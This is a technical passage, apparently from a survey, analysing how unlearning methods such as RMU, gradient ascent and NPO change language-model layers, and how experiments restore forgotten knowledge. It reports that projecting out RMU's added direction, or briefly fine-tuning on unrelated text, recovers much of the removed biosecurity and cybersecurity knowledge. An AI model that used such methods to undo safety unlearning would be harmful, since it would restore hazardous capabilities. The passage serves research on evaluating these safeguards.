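If $\varepsilon$ were noise, subtracting $cu$ would leave nothing useful. Arditi and Chughtai ran a similar test on the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They gave both the original and unlearned models a few hazardous prompts and compared the residual streams at the last token. The activations began to differ sharply at the input to layer 8, which is the output of layer 7, where the loss was applied. Their length also jumped there.

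The average difference between the two models' activations gave an estimate $\hat u$ of the added direction, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. They then removed it from the residual stream at every layer while the unlearned model ran:

$$x \;\to\; x - (x \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u.$$

With the intervention, the model wrote coherent sentences instead of gibberish, though its answers still differed from the original model's. On WMDP, the intervention recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biosecurity and about 45% in cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' scores, those rates would raise accuracy from 31% to roughly 54% in biosecurity and from 28% to roughly 35% in cybersecurity.

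The later layers receive only what the residual stream carries, so the remainder must still hold much information about the question. Dang and colleagues' assumption therefore describes this model poorly, at least on WMDP questions. The original weights above layer 7 can still use that information to answer many of the questions correctly.

The part that did not come back is harder to interpret. Split $h$ into its component along $u$ and the rest, $h_{\perp}$. The forget term splits exactly in the same way:

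$$\lVert h - cu \rVert^2 = (h \cdot u - c)^2 + \lVert h_{\perp} \rVert^2.$$

Training can shrink the first term by adding a multiple of $u$, which masks the existing content without changing it, but can shrink the second only by cancelling that content. Arditi and Chughtai's intervention undoes the first kind of change but cannot undo the second. They propose a similar explanation in terms of MLP neurons, in which value vectors that once contributed something useful on hazardous text now write junk, and removing the junk does not restore the useful contribution. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive. Some of the gap may also be an artefact of the method, since an average over a few prompts only approximates the added direction, and projecting out this estimate also removes anything the original model wrote along it.

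In an earlier test, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to pick the right WMDP answer from the activations at each layer of an RMU model. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than mask knowledge. But such classifiers can detect only what the model has computed on that prompt. If the added vector stops the later layers from working out the answer, they have nothing to detect, even when the weights that would have produced the answer are intact.

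Further training provides similar evidence. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP accuracy recovered. That alone proves little, because the forget set could have taught the model the material again. However, one of RMU's developers recalls in a comment under Arditi and Chughtai's post that Fabien Roger had restored WMDP performance by fine-tuning on a little unrelated text, which could not have taught the material.

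### Why the depth of the steering layer matters

Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 in Zephyr-7B and varied the steering layer from 3 to 31, each time training that layer and the two below it. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. Up to about layer 10, forget-set activations started out shorter than $c$ and grew toward it during training. In later layers, they started out longer than $c$, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss did not converge.

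Training does not shrink a long vector to length 6.5, even though the loss allows it, and the split of the forget term suggests why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have length 3 at layer 7 and length 60 at layer 25, and that they start out perpendicular to $u$. The easiest change for the trained layers to learn is to add the same vector, $cu$, to the activation of every forget-set token.

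| | Layer 7 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the original activation | 3 | 60 |
| Forget term before training | 9 + 42.25 = 51.25 | 3,600 + 42.25 = 3,642.25 |
| Forget term after adding $cu$ | 9 | 3,600 |
| Reduction | 82% | 1% |
| Angle by which the activation turns | 65° | 6° |

At layer 7, the easy change removes most of the loss and turns the activation most of the way toward $u$. At layer 25, it removes almost none of the loss and turns the activation by only 6°, so the later layers receive nearly their usual input. The remaining loss of 3,600 comes from the content of the residual stream, which differs from token to token. To remove it, three output matrices would have to cancel everything that the layers below them had added to the stream, while a retain term with a weight of 1,200 penalizes any side effect on other text.

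The same geometry explains the effect of increasing $c$ at a fixed layer. The cosine between the new activation and $u$ is $c/\sqrt{c^2 + \lVert h_{\perp}\rVert^2}$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. Dang and colleagues observed this at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, along with lower WMDP accuracy and, at large $c$, much lower MMLU scores.

They offer a second reason for the effect of depth. They added a fixed noise vector to the average forget-set activation at different layers and measured the relative change in the next layer's output. The change shrank with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and they infer that later layers need a larger perturbation. This is probably not a separate cause. The same noise vector is a smaller fraction of a longer activation, so the measured sensitivity would fall with depth even if every layer were equally sensitive to noise of the same relative size.

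### Adaptive RMU

To fix this, Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces the fixed length $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's length. The target becomes $\beta \lVert h_0 \rVert u$, and they report results for $\beta = 5$. In the example above, the target lengths would be 15 at layer 7 and 300 at layer 25. Adding the target vector would remove 96% of the forget term and turn the activation by 79° at both layers. Adaptive RMU also avoids a search over $c$ for every layer, although it still requires choosing $\beta$.

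In Zephyr-7B with $\ell = 7$, Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU in the same experiments, and MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%. Its advantage over RMU in unlearning was larger at later layers, where it reduced accuracy by a further 15.6% on biosecurity and 9.6% on cybersecurity, averaged over layers 11 to 31.

It did not make all layers equally good. The next table gives biosecurity accuracy and MMLU accuracy, in that order, for three other models at a selection of steering layers:

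| Steering layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 3 | 65.0 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 54.5 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 54.9 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 47.4 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 |
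| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Unlearning at layer 7 works in all three models, and unlearning at the last layer has no effect in any of them. Results at the layers in between depend on the model. In Llama-3-8B, biosecurity unlearning had almost no effect at layers 10 to 14 but worked again at later layers, lowering accuracy to 33.7% at layer 21. Cybersecurity accuracy still fell at layers 10 to 14, from 43.9% to between 30% and 35%, so the weak layers differ by subject even within one model. Zephyr-7B showed a comparable gap when Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove knowledge of economics, law and physics. Accuracy on these subjects fell most at layers 5 to 11 and again at layers 20 and 21, and much less at most layers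 in between.

Activation length can't explain these gaps, because Adaptive RMU already corrects for it. Some of the unevenness may be chance. Unlearning fails on Yi-6B at layer 8 but succeeds at layers 7 and 9, which looks more like one bad run than a property of layer 8. The tables give only one figure per layer, with no repeat runs.

RMU may fail at the last layer, layer 31, because no attention follows it. The model predicts its answer from the vector at the prompt's final token, and only attention can carry information there from earlier tokens. When RMU steers layer 7, it distorts the vector of every hazardous word in a question, and later attention blocks spread the distortion to the final token. When it steers layer 31, only a change at the final token itself can affect the answer. In WMDP's format that token is part of "Answer:", and by the last layer its vector may mostly encode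 which letter comes next. Few keys would match that vector on biology questions without also matching it on other multiple-choice questions.

### Other searches for the best layer

Wang and colleagues recommend a different depth, the middle layer. They applied RMU to Llama-2-7B on the TOFU data at layers 11, 22 and 33, with $c$ set to 0, 1 or 5, and tracked the G-effect during training. (The model has 32 layers, so their numbering probably counts the embedding as one.) Training was unstable at layer 33, and a badly chosen $c$ could push the model in the opposite direction from unlearning. For their benchmark runs, they used layer 21 with $c = 2$.

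According to Dang and colleagues' account, RMU should fail at layer 21 with so small a target, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues analyze the RMU loss with only the forget term, without the retain term, and they don't mention restricting training to three layers. Training can therefore cancel the existing content of the residual stream much more freely, so a small $c$ is no obstacle. The missing retain term would also explain why they found that RMU harmed other data about as much as the forget set. In addition, their model had learned the facts through brief fine-tuning, whereas Dang and colleagues' had learned them in pretraining. The failure at layers 11 to 31 in Zephyr-7B is best taken as a result about one value of $c$ combined with one set of restrictions.

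Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) ran a third search for *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, which studies whether several changes to one model interfere with each other. For Llama-3-8B they selected layer 3, with $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and 250 batches. Most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or badly damaged it, and for Yi 1.5 9B they found none that worked. They list the candidate layers as "3, 17", so they may have tried only those two. Adaptive RMU did much better at layers 5 to 7 of Llama-3-8B than at layer 3, so the search may have missed the best layers.

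Steering at the last layers worked poorly in all of the searches. Early layers are the safest choice on WMDP, but the exact layer depends on the model, the length of the target vector and the training restrictions. These results don't show where the model stores hazardous knowledge. A layer can work well for steering because its activation vectors are short and many attention blocks come after it, whether or not it stores any facts.

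Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested whether RMU interferes with other edits to the same layers. They combined it with MEMIT, a method that rewrites individual facts by changing MLP weights in layers 4 to 8. The two methods coexisted about equally well whether or not their layers overlapped, and their order hardly mattered. If the two methods act through value vectors that respond to different inputs, they would interfere little with each other, even within a single matrix.

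### Variants that change the target

RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compared its own null-space projection method with RMU on WMDP, using Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B. On both models, its method reached lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU. In general, a null-space projection limits a change to directions that have no effect on a chosen set of inputs. This builds in the protection that RMU's retain term only encourages through a penalty.

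Other work also steers activations but changes the target. For dangerous knowledge, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) proposes a version of RMU based on cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so this loss would not need a target length matched to each layer. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that length mattered and direction did not, because the blocks above the steering layer normalize their input, which removes the extra length. Adding a long vector works because it turns the activation away from its original direction, and a cosine loss optimizes that change directly.

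For toxic text, the same work uses several layers instead of a single steering layer. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, at each layer and uses the probes' directions in a loss that covers all these layers. These directions are learned from the model's activations, whereas RMU draws its direction at random. A probe direction shows where toxicity can be read from the activations, but the weights may produce it elsewhere.

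## Comparing weights and activations before and after unlearning

Gradient ascent and NPO don't require researchers to choose which layers to change, so comparing the model before and after unlearning can reveal a pattern they did not build in. A common claim is that these methods mainly change the late layers and the unembedding and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged. For example, *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) concludes that unlearning operates "primarily in later decoding layers". The evidence includes comparisons of weights and comparisons of activations, which give different results.

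### How much the unembedding changes

Hong and colleagues used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. After unlearning, the weights of the unembedding and normalization layers had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the originals. They therefore left both out of their restoration experiments, though they added that even such small changes might affect behaviour.

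To see how small the changes are, treat a matrix as one long vector, and let $\rho$ be the length of the change divided by the length of the original. If the change is perpendicular to the original weights, then

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}},$$

and a similarity of 0.999 corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.045$. The unembedding could therefore have changed by up to 4.5% of its length.

The unembedding may have changed no less than the other matrices. Suppose a typical weight has a size of 0.02, and training takes 60 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. A weight that takes a full step in the same direction every time moves by 0.0006, or 3%. A matrix in which every weight moved this much would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.9995 with its original. At settings like these, every matrix in the model would pass the 0.999 test, so the result does not show that the unembedding changed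 less than the others.

Cosine similarity also ignores scale. Doubling every weight in the unembedding leaves the similarity at 1 but doubles every score, which concentrates the model's output probability on the tokens that were already most likely.

The measure can also miss a large change to a few tokens, and a concept's name rarely takes more than a few. Llama-2's unembedding has 32,000 rows. If all rows have the same length and training turns only 32 of them perpendicular to their original directions, the similarity of the whole matrix is $1 - 32/32{,}000 = 0.999$.

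Hong and colleagues' check makes it unlikely that DPO and gradient difference change the unembedding extensively, but they could still make a small, targeted change. Hong and colleagues did not report the check for plain gradient ascent, and Wang and colleagues found a clear G-effect in the unembedding under that method but almost none under NPO.

### Layer-by-layer weight comparisons

The most detailed account of how gradient ascent and NPO change weights comes from a model that handles images as well as text. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which a vision encoder turns an image into vectors and a small connecting module passes them to a language model. Their main benchmark contains 500 fictitious people, each with a portrait, seven questions about the image and seven that use only text. They trained on the image questions alone and updated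 both the vision encoder and the language model.

One study selected the individual weights that changed most during unlearning and plotted what share of each module in each layer they made up. Gradient ascent and NPO produced similar maps. The most-changed weights were mainly in the MLPs of middle layers and the attention blocks of shallow and middle layers, while the late layers did not stand out.

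Some of this pattern may be specific to images. Huo and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow attention layers transfer visual information, so text-only unlearning might change those layers less. The unlearning was also weak, and the pattern may differ in a run that forgets more. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy on the image questions about the forgotten people fell only from 45.8% to 43.2%. Accuracy on the text questions about them fell from 38.4% to 32.5% under gradient ascent and to 33.6% under NPO.

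The cutoff can also make small differences between layers look large, because the list includes only the weights that moved furthest. If the unlearning runs used Adam, as the fine-tuning before them did, then most weights with steady gradients moved by similar amounts, and a layer missing from the list might have moved almost as far as those on it.

For text-only models, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the cutoff by measuring the length of the weight change in each layer relative to the original weights. It compares its own method, REPO, with NPO and DPO on removing toxic language. REPO changed the weights more than the other two and concentrated its changes in the deeper layers, while the changes from NPO and DPO were more diffuse. The paper attributes REPO's pattern to its loss, which acts directly on the activations of the final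 layer.

One comparison does fit the late-layer claim. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama-3.2-1B on the 1% version of TOFU. Task arithmetic usually fine-tunes the model on the forget set, records how the weights changed, and subtracts that change (the "task vector") from the original model. In the query, key and value matrices, the task vector's entries were larger in two middle layers than in the first two, and largest in the last two.

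This is weak evidence about gradient ascent, though. The two methods start in the same direction, since subtracting a step of ordinary training is the same as taking a step of gradient ascent. They then diverge because the gradient grows during training only in gradient ascent. The comparison also leaves out the MLPs. The same paper found that parameters in both the shallow and the final layers were more sensitive to the difference between the forget and retain sets, so this pattern is not confined to late layers either.

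### Activations at the end of the prompt

Xiang and colleagues wanted to know whether facts unlearned in one language stay available in others. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B, and then unlearned 1% of the authors. The layer profiles come from runs that trained all the weights toward refusals with DPO, with a penalty that kept predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. (They tried gradient ascent and NPO in other experiments.)

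For every question about a forgotten author, Xiang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the original and unlearned models' residual streams at the last token of the prompt. It stayed very high for the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply, though Chinese showed a slightly larger drop in the earlier layers. The similarity between an English question and its translation also followed almost the same curve in both models until the later layers. Xiang and colleagues infer that unlearning mainly affects how the model turns its internal representation into words.

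Comparing activations at the last token of the prompt makes a late drop almost inevitable, because the last layer's vector at that token determines the first word of the answer. If the original model starts with the author's name and the unlearned model starts with "I'm", those vectors have to differ.

Comparing activations only at the last token can also hide much of what changes in earlier layers. The model looks up a fact at the subject's name, and attention moves the result to the end of the prompt only in later layers. If unlearning had damaged the lookup in layer 5, the vector at the last token would still look normal until attention read from the damaged position. High similarity in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the lookup survived.

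Xiang and colleagues also measured distances, after scaling every vector to length 1. They split the change for question $i$ at layer $\ell$ into two parts,

$$\Delta_i^{\ell} = g^{\ell} + \varepsilon_i^{\ell},$$

where $g^{\ell}$ is the average change over all forget-set questions and $\varepsilon_i^{\ell}$ is specific to one question. For most languages, the length of $g^{\ell}$ was roughly constant across layers, while the question-specific part grew toward the output. Chinese was again an exception, with a spike in the average change around layers 8 to 18.

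Part of the change was present well before the late layers, and it probably affects behaviour. The team estimated the average change from a separate unlearning run on other authors and subtracted it at three consecutive layers of the unlearned model. In the middle and later layers, doing this recovered over half of the lost performance on English questions.

Unlearning also did not return the model's activations to those of the pretrained model, which had not been trained on TOFU. They stayed about as far from the pretrained model's activations as the original model's were.

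### Activations in toxicity unlearning

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* tracked training layer by layer for a different target, toxic text. Layer $\ell$ contributes $(x^{\ell} \cdot v^{\ell})^2$ to the loss, where $x^{\ell}$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text and $v^{\ell}$ is the probe's toxicity direction for that layer. The main experiments covered nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model.

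Late layers typically started with the highest loss and changed the most, but not always in the intended direction:

| Model | What happened to the loss during training |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Fell most consistently across layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rose in earlier layers, fell in middle and late layers |
| Olmo3-7B | Rose sharply in late layers, fell in others |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exceeded 80 in some late layers |

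Part of the difference between early and late layers may come from the length of the activations. Activations tend to be longer in later layers, and because the loss squares a dot product, an activation ten times as long gives a loss a hundred times as large at the same angle. The method also trained the model on this loss at exactly these layers. The results suggest that one model's depth profile may not carry over to another, even with the same method and target, but they don't show where gradient ascent or NPO would act.

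### Mild and severe unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured activations under gradient ascent and NPO over a wide range of settings. Their six main methods were gradient ascent, two versions of it with a retain term, NPO, NPO with a retain term, and training on random labels. They also tested four others, including RMU. The forget sets were scientific abstracts and GitHub code for Yi-6B, and mathematics problems for Qwen-2.5-7B. The mathematics problems had no well-defined retain set, so Xu and colleagues ran only gradient ascent, NPO and random labels on them.

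They made unlearning more severe in two ways, by raising the learning rate from 0.000003 to 0.00003 and by sending up to 100 removal requests in a row. After each run, they briefly fine-tuned the unlearned model on a dataset the same size as the forget set to see whether its abilities came back. They then compared the original, unlearned and retrained models with four measures:

- PCA similarity takes the direction along which a layer's activations vary most and computes its cosine similarity between two models.
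- PCA shift is the distance the average activation has moved along that direction.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other. A value of 1 means that the activations match up to a rotation and a change of scale.
- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of each weight. If it falls, the loss has become less sensitive to that weight.

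A single unlearning request had little lasting effect. Gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4% at the lowest learning rate and to 58.2% at 0.000006, the highest rate used for single requests. Models unlearned with random labels, or with gradient ascent plus a penalty on retain-set changes, returned to about 77% after one round of fine-tuning on the forget set.

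With many requests, the outcome depended mostly on severity. The following pattern comes mainly from gradient ascent on Yi-6B:

| | Milder settings | Severe settings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can collapse on both forget and retain sets | Collapses on both |
| PCA similarity and shift | Similarity stays high, shift stays limited | Similarity falls sharply, shift becomes large |
| CKA | Stays near 1 | Falls sharply in deep layers |
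| Fisher information | Returns to its original range after fine-tuning | Stays low after fine-tuning |
| Effect of brief fine-tuning | Restores performance | Does not fully restore it |

The drop in CKA in deep layers is the best evidence that gradient ascent changes the later part of the network. But the drop appears in the runs that ruin the model, and Xu and colleagues get nearly the same results on forget-set text, retain-set text and unrelated text. A change that affects all text alike looks more like general damage than the removal of particular facts. In the mild runs, where forgetting is closer to what a developer would want, CKA barely changes in any layer.

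That does not mean nothing changed. CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing models, so adding the same vector to every activation leaves it at exactly 1. A constant shift like the one Xiang and colleagues found would be invisible to it. PCA similarity has a different weakness. By Xu and colleagues' own analysis, the angle of the first direction can change by an amount proportional to

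$$\frac{\lVert E' \rVert}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2},$$

where $E'$ is the change in the activations and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances along the first two directions. If those variances are nearly equal, a tiny change can swing the first direction a long way.

### Why a small change near the scores can be enough

Xu and colleagues explain the mild runs by the sensitivity of the output. For a small change $\delta\theta$ in the weights, the log probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes by about

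$$\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) \cdot \delta\theta.$$

A small change to weights with large gradients can severely reduce accuracy. The paper gives the unembedding and the normalization layers as examples.

A small weight change can suppress the answer to the Michael Jordan prompt. Suppose the model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.9, and the vector entering the unembedding has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, so its length is 64. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to the unembedding row for "basketball", in the direction opposite to the incoming vector, lowers the word's score by 6.4. This divides the odds of "basketball" by about 600 and reduces its probability to about 0.015. If a typical entry in the row is 0.02, the 
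change is 8% of one row out of 32,000. The cosine similarity of the whole matrix before and after the change would stay above 0.999999, and no activation before the unembedding would change.

This shows that accuracy can collapse while the inner features stay intact, but not that unlearning works this way in practice. Xu and colleagues' layer-wise measures would also look normal if small weight changes throughout the model combined to lower the answer's score. A change confined to the unembedding can't explain Xiang and colleagues' results, because it would have left the similarity at 1 in every layer.

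For the severe runs, Xu and colleagues add a second argument, about what happens when many layers change together. They model the network as a chain of matrices in which unlearning turns each $W_i$ into $W_i + E_i$. With two layers and no nonlinear functions, the output matrix changes by

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1) - W_2 W_1 = E_2 W_1 + W_2 E_1 + E_2 E_1.$$

The first two terms each involve a change to one layer, and the last appears only because both layers changed. With more layers, every combination of changed layers has its own term.

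Suppose each changed layer can add at most a fraction $e$ to the size of what passes through it. The total change across $k$ changed layers is then at most $(1+e)^k - 1$. With three layers and $e = 10\%$, the bound is 33%, of which 30 points come from single-layer terms. With 32 layers, it is about 2,000%, of which only 320 points come from single-layer terms. Xu and colleagues connect changes in a few layers with reversible forgetting and changes in many layers with permanent collapse.

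The argument makes it plausible that broad changes do disproportionate damage, but it leaves out the residual stream, which gives every layer a direct path to the output. It also equates a large change with a permanent one, although further training could in principle undo a large change too. Most importantly for the late-layer claim, the expansion treats all layers alike, so it gives no reason to expect the late ones to change more.

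### How differences build up along the residual stream

In all the activation profiles above, a difference after layer 25 may have started in any of the layers below it. The same problem complicated Billa's fine-tuning results.

A simplified model shows how misleading this can be. Let $r_{\ell}$ be the distance between the two models' vectors after layer $\ell$, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Suppose the changed weights in every layer add 0.004 to this distance, and every layer also enlarges the difference it receives by 10%:

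$$r_{\ell} = 1.1\, r_{\ell-1} + 0.004, \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

In a contrasting example, unlearning changes only layer 1, where the activations before and after unlearning are now 0.04 apart. Layers 2 to 32 keep their original weights, but each enlarges the difference by 10%. For activation vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity at layer $\ell$ is $1 - r_{\ell}^2/2$, where $r_{\ell}$ is the distance at that layer.

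| After layer | Distance, equal changes in every layer | Cosine | Distance, change in layer 1 only | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.08 | 0.997 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.990 | 0.17 | 0.986 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.937 | 0.36 | 0.936 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.676 | 0.77 | 0.705 |

Unlearning changed all layers of the first model equally and left the last 31 layers of the second unchanged. In both models, however, cosine similarity stays high for most of the depth and drops steeply near the end, so someone who saw only the cosines would probably conclude that unlearning acted on the last few layers.

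The square in the cosine formula makes the drop look more abrupt than it is. If every layer changes equally, the distance roughly triples between layers 8 and 16, but the similarity falls by only 0.009. Between layers 24 and 32, the distance grows by a smaller factor, but the similarity falls by 0.26.

The 10% figure is invented, and real layers need not all enlarge a difference. If a layer adds a lot of content that is the same in both models, the relative difference shrinks, and an early change may become hard to detect. Whether the difference grows or shrinks, the profile combines the effect of each layer's new weights with differences inherited from earlier layers. A fairer comparison would feed the same input to layer 25 of both models and compare only what that layer adds to the residual stream. Restoring original parts, as Hong and colleagues did, addresses the problem by looking at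 the model's behaviour instead.

### How far the late-layer claim holds

The claim is partly right about activations. Under DPO, the activation vector at the end of the prompt changes most in the late layers, and severe gradient ascent also distorts late layers most. Changes that accumulate along the residual stream could produce both patterns without any special change to the late layers' weights.

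For gradient ascent and NPO, weight comparisons give little support to the claim that unlearning mainly changes deep layers. In LLaVA, the most-changed weights were in middle and shallow layers, and NPO's changes in a text-only model were diffuse. Task vectors do increase with depth, but that result comes from a different method and covers only attention matrices. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning applied to deep layers fails to erase knowledge, which also counts slightly against the claim. If unrestricted methods worked mainly by changing deep layers, restricting them to those layers should make them only slightly less effective.

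NPO probably depends very little on the unembedding, since its G-effect there was negligible. Gradient ascent may well use it, especially late in training, and a cosine similarity of 0.999 would not rule that out.

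## Restoring original parts to find what carries the forgetting

Activation profiles mix each layer's own changes with those inherited from earlier layers, so some researchers instead put one part of the original model into the unlearned model, layer by layer, to see which parts are enough to bring the forgotten answer back. The result depends heavily on whether they move weights or activations, and on which model receives them.

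### Moving weights and moving activations

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models on the same input, whereas causal tracing runs one model on two inputs. The method copies a component's activation from one model to the same component in the other. In that work, copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B made Llama-7B as good as the fine-tuned model at keeping track of entities in a text.

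Copying weights can give a very different answer from copying activations. Take the Michael Jordan example again, in which unlearning changes only an attention head in layer 1 and the fact sits in the MLP of layer 5:

| Copied from the original model into the unlearned one | Does "basketball" return? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the layer 1 head | Yes |
| Weights of the layer 5 MLP | No, because they never changed |
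| Coefficients of the layer 5 MLP | Yes |
| Residual stream after the last layer | Yes |

Copying the original model's weights into the unlearned model identifies the layer that unlearning changed. Copying activations can restore the forgotten knowledge at that layer and at later points too, because an activation carries the results of everything computed before it.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for moving weights. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, then ran the pretrained model with fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions only. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them at all the other positions restored almost none.

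In Gemma and Llama 3, much of what mattered at the last token was in late layers. The attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the network recovered most of the performance if the receiving model had already trained on sentences of the same form. The facts in TOFU also come from fine-tuning, so some of the weights specific to them may be in late MLPs.

Copying weights and copying activations can also point to different depths for the same behaviour. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained model with a version trained to follow instructions. Copying weights pointed to shallow components as likely sources of the new behaviour, while copying activations pointed to attention heads in middle layers, which gather the signal and pass it on. A component's activations can therefore have a large effect on a behaviour even when the weights responsible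 for it are elsewhere.

### Which model receives the part

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. In unlearning, copying an original part into the unlearned model tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying an unlearned part into the original model tests whether the original part was necessary to produce it.

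The two tests can give different results. Suppose unlearning damages two parts of the model, A and B. If an answer requires both, restoring either one alone does nothing, so the sufficiency test identifies neither, but putting either damaged part into the original model breaks the answer. If either part is enough alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but putting one damaged part into the original model has no effect because the other still works.

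Real models show signs of such overlap. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) copied weights from a multimodal model fine-tuned on people's identities into its pretrained version. Copying only the MLP weights produced about 80% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying only the attention weights produced 58%. These shares add up to well over 100%, so the MLP and attention weights can partly substitute for each other.

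### Restoring coefficients, attention outputs and value vectors

Hong and colleagues ran the best-known restoration experiment on unlearned language models. It used the LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B models from their unembedding check, which they had unlearned with DPO and gradient difference on passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from a replication of LLaMA's. They then restored original parts to the unlearned models, five consecutive layers at a time, in three separate experiments:

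- the MLP coefficients $m$, which are activations
- the value vectors $W_V$, which are weights
- the outputs $A$ of the attention blocks, which are activations

They measured success with the Knowledge Recovery Score,

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{restored}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

Each loss is the mean squared difference between a model's token scores and the original model's, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. A KRS of 0 means the restoration brought the scores no closer to the original model's, and a KRS of 1 means the scores match.

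| Restored part | Knowledge Recovery Score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or deep layers | Above 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Coefficients of the last two or three MLPs | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude from these results that unlearning by fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge, mainly through the coefficients of the last MLPs, and leaves the knowledge in the value vectors intact.

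KRS squares the errors, which makes partial recoveries look larger. At a KRS of 0.8, the typical error in a token's score is still $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 45%, of what it was before the restoration. At 0.3, it is 84%.

The KRS also covers the whole vocabulary, of which the answer is a tiny part. Suppose unlearning lowers the right token's score by 10 and moves each of the other 31,999 scores by 1. Restoring only the right token's score could make the model answer correctly again, yet the KRS would be about 0.003. If unlearning had instead lowered every score by the same amount, undoing that would bring the KRS to 1 without changing any probabilities. A KRS of 0.8 therefore shows that the model's output as a whole has moved back toward the original, but the model may still not recall the fact.

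The result for value vectors is weaker than it looks, because each value vector is multiplied by its coefficient. In the two-vector example from the first section, the altered coefficients are (0, 1), so the first value vector contributes nothing. Restoring it would have no effect even if unlearning had destroyed it.

The coefficient experiment gives better evidence that value vectors survived. It combined the original coefficients with the unlearned model's value vectors, and the scores mostly recovered. The value vectors in the last few layers must therefore still push toward nearly the same tokens as before. Recovery also began to rise from about layer 20, in the middle of the network. The experiment gives much less evidence about value vectors in earlier layers, where causal tracing places much of the fact lookup.

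### Why late coefficients restore so much

The main objection to Hong and colleagues' conclusion is that late activations already carry the answer. By the last three layers of the original model, earlier layers have usually retrieved the fact and moved it to the final token, so the coefficients in those last layers reflect it. Copying them into the unlearned model would restore much of the original output no matter where unlearning had changed the model.

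Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting the input and then restoring only the neuron's output makes the circuit predict "Prize" again. The experiment therefore identifies the neuron but not the head, which the circuit normally also needs.

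Late layers also have an advantage because of their position in the network. A signal restored in layer 15 has to pass through many layers that unlearning may have altered, and these can weaken it, while one restored in the last layer goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding. Recovery would therefore tend to rise with depth even if unlearning had changed all layers equally.

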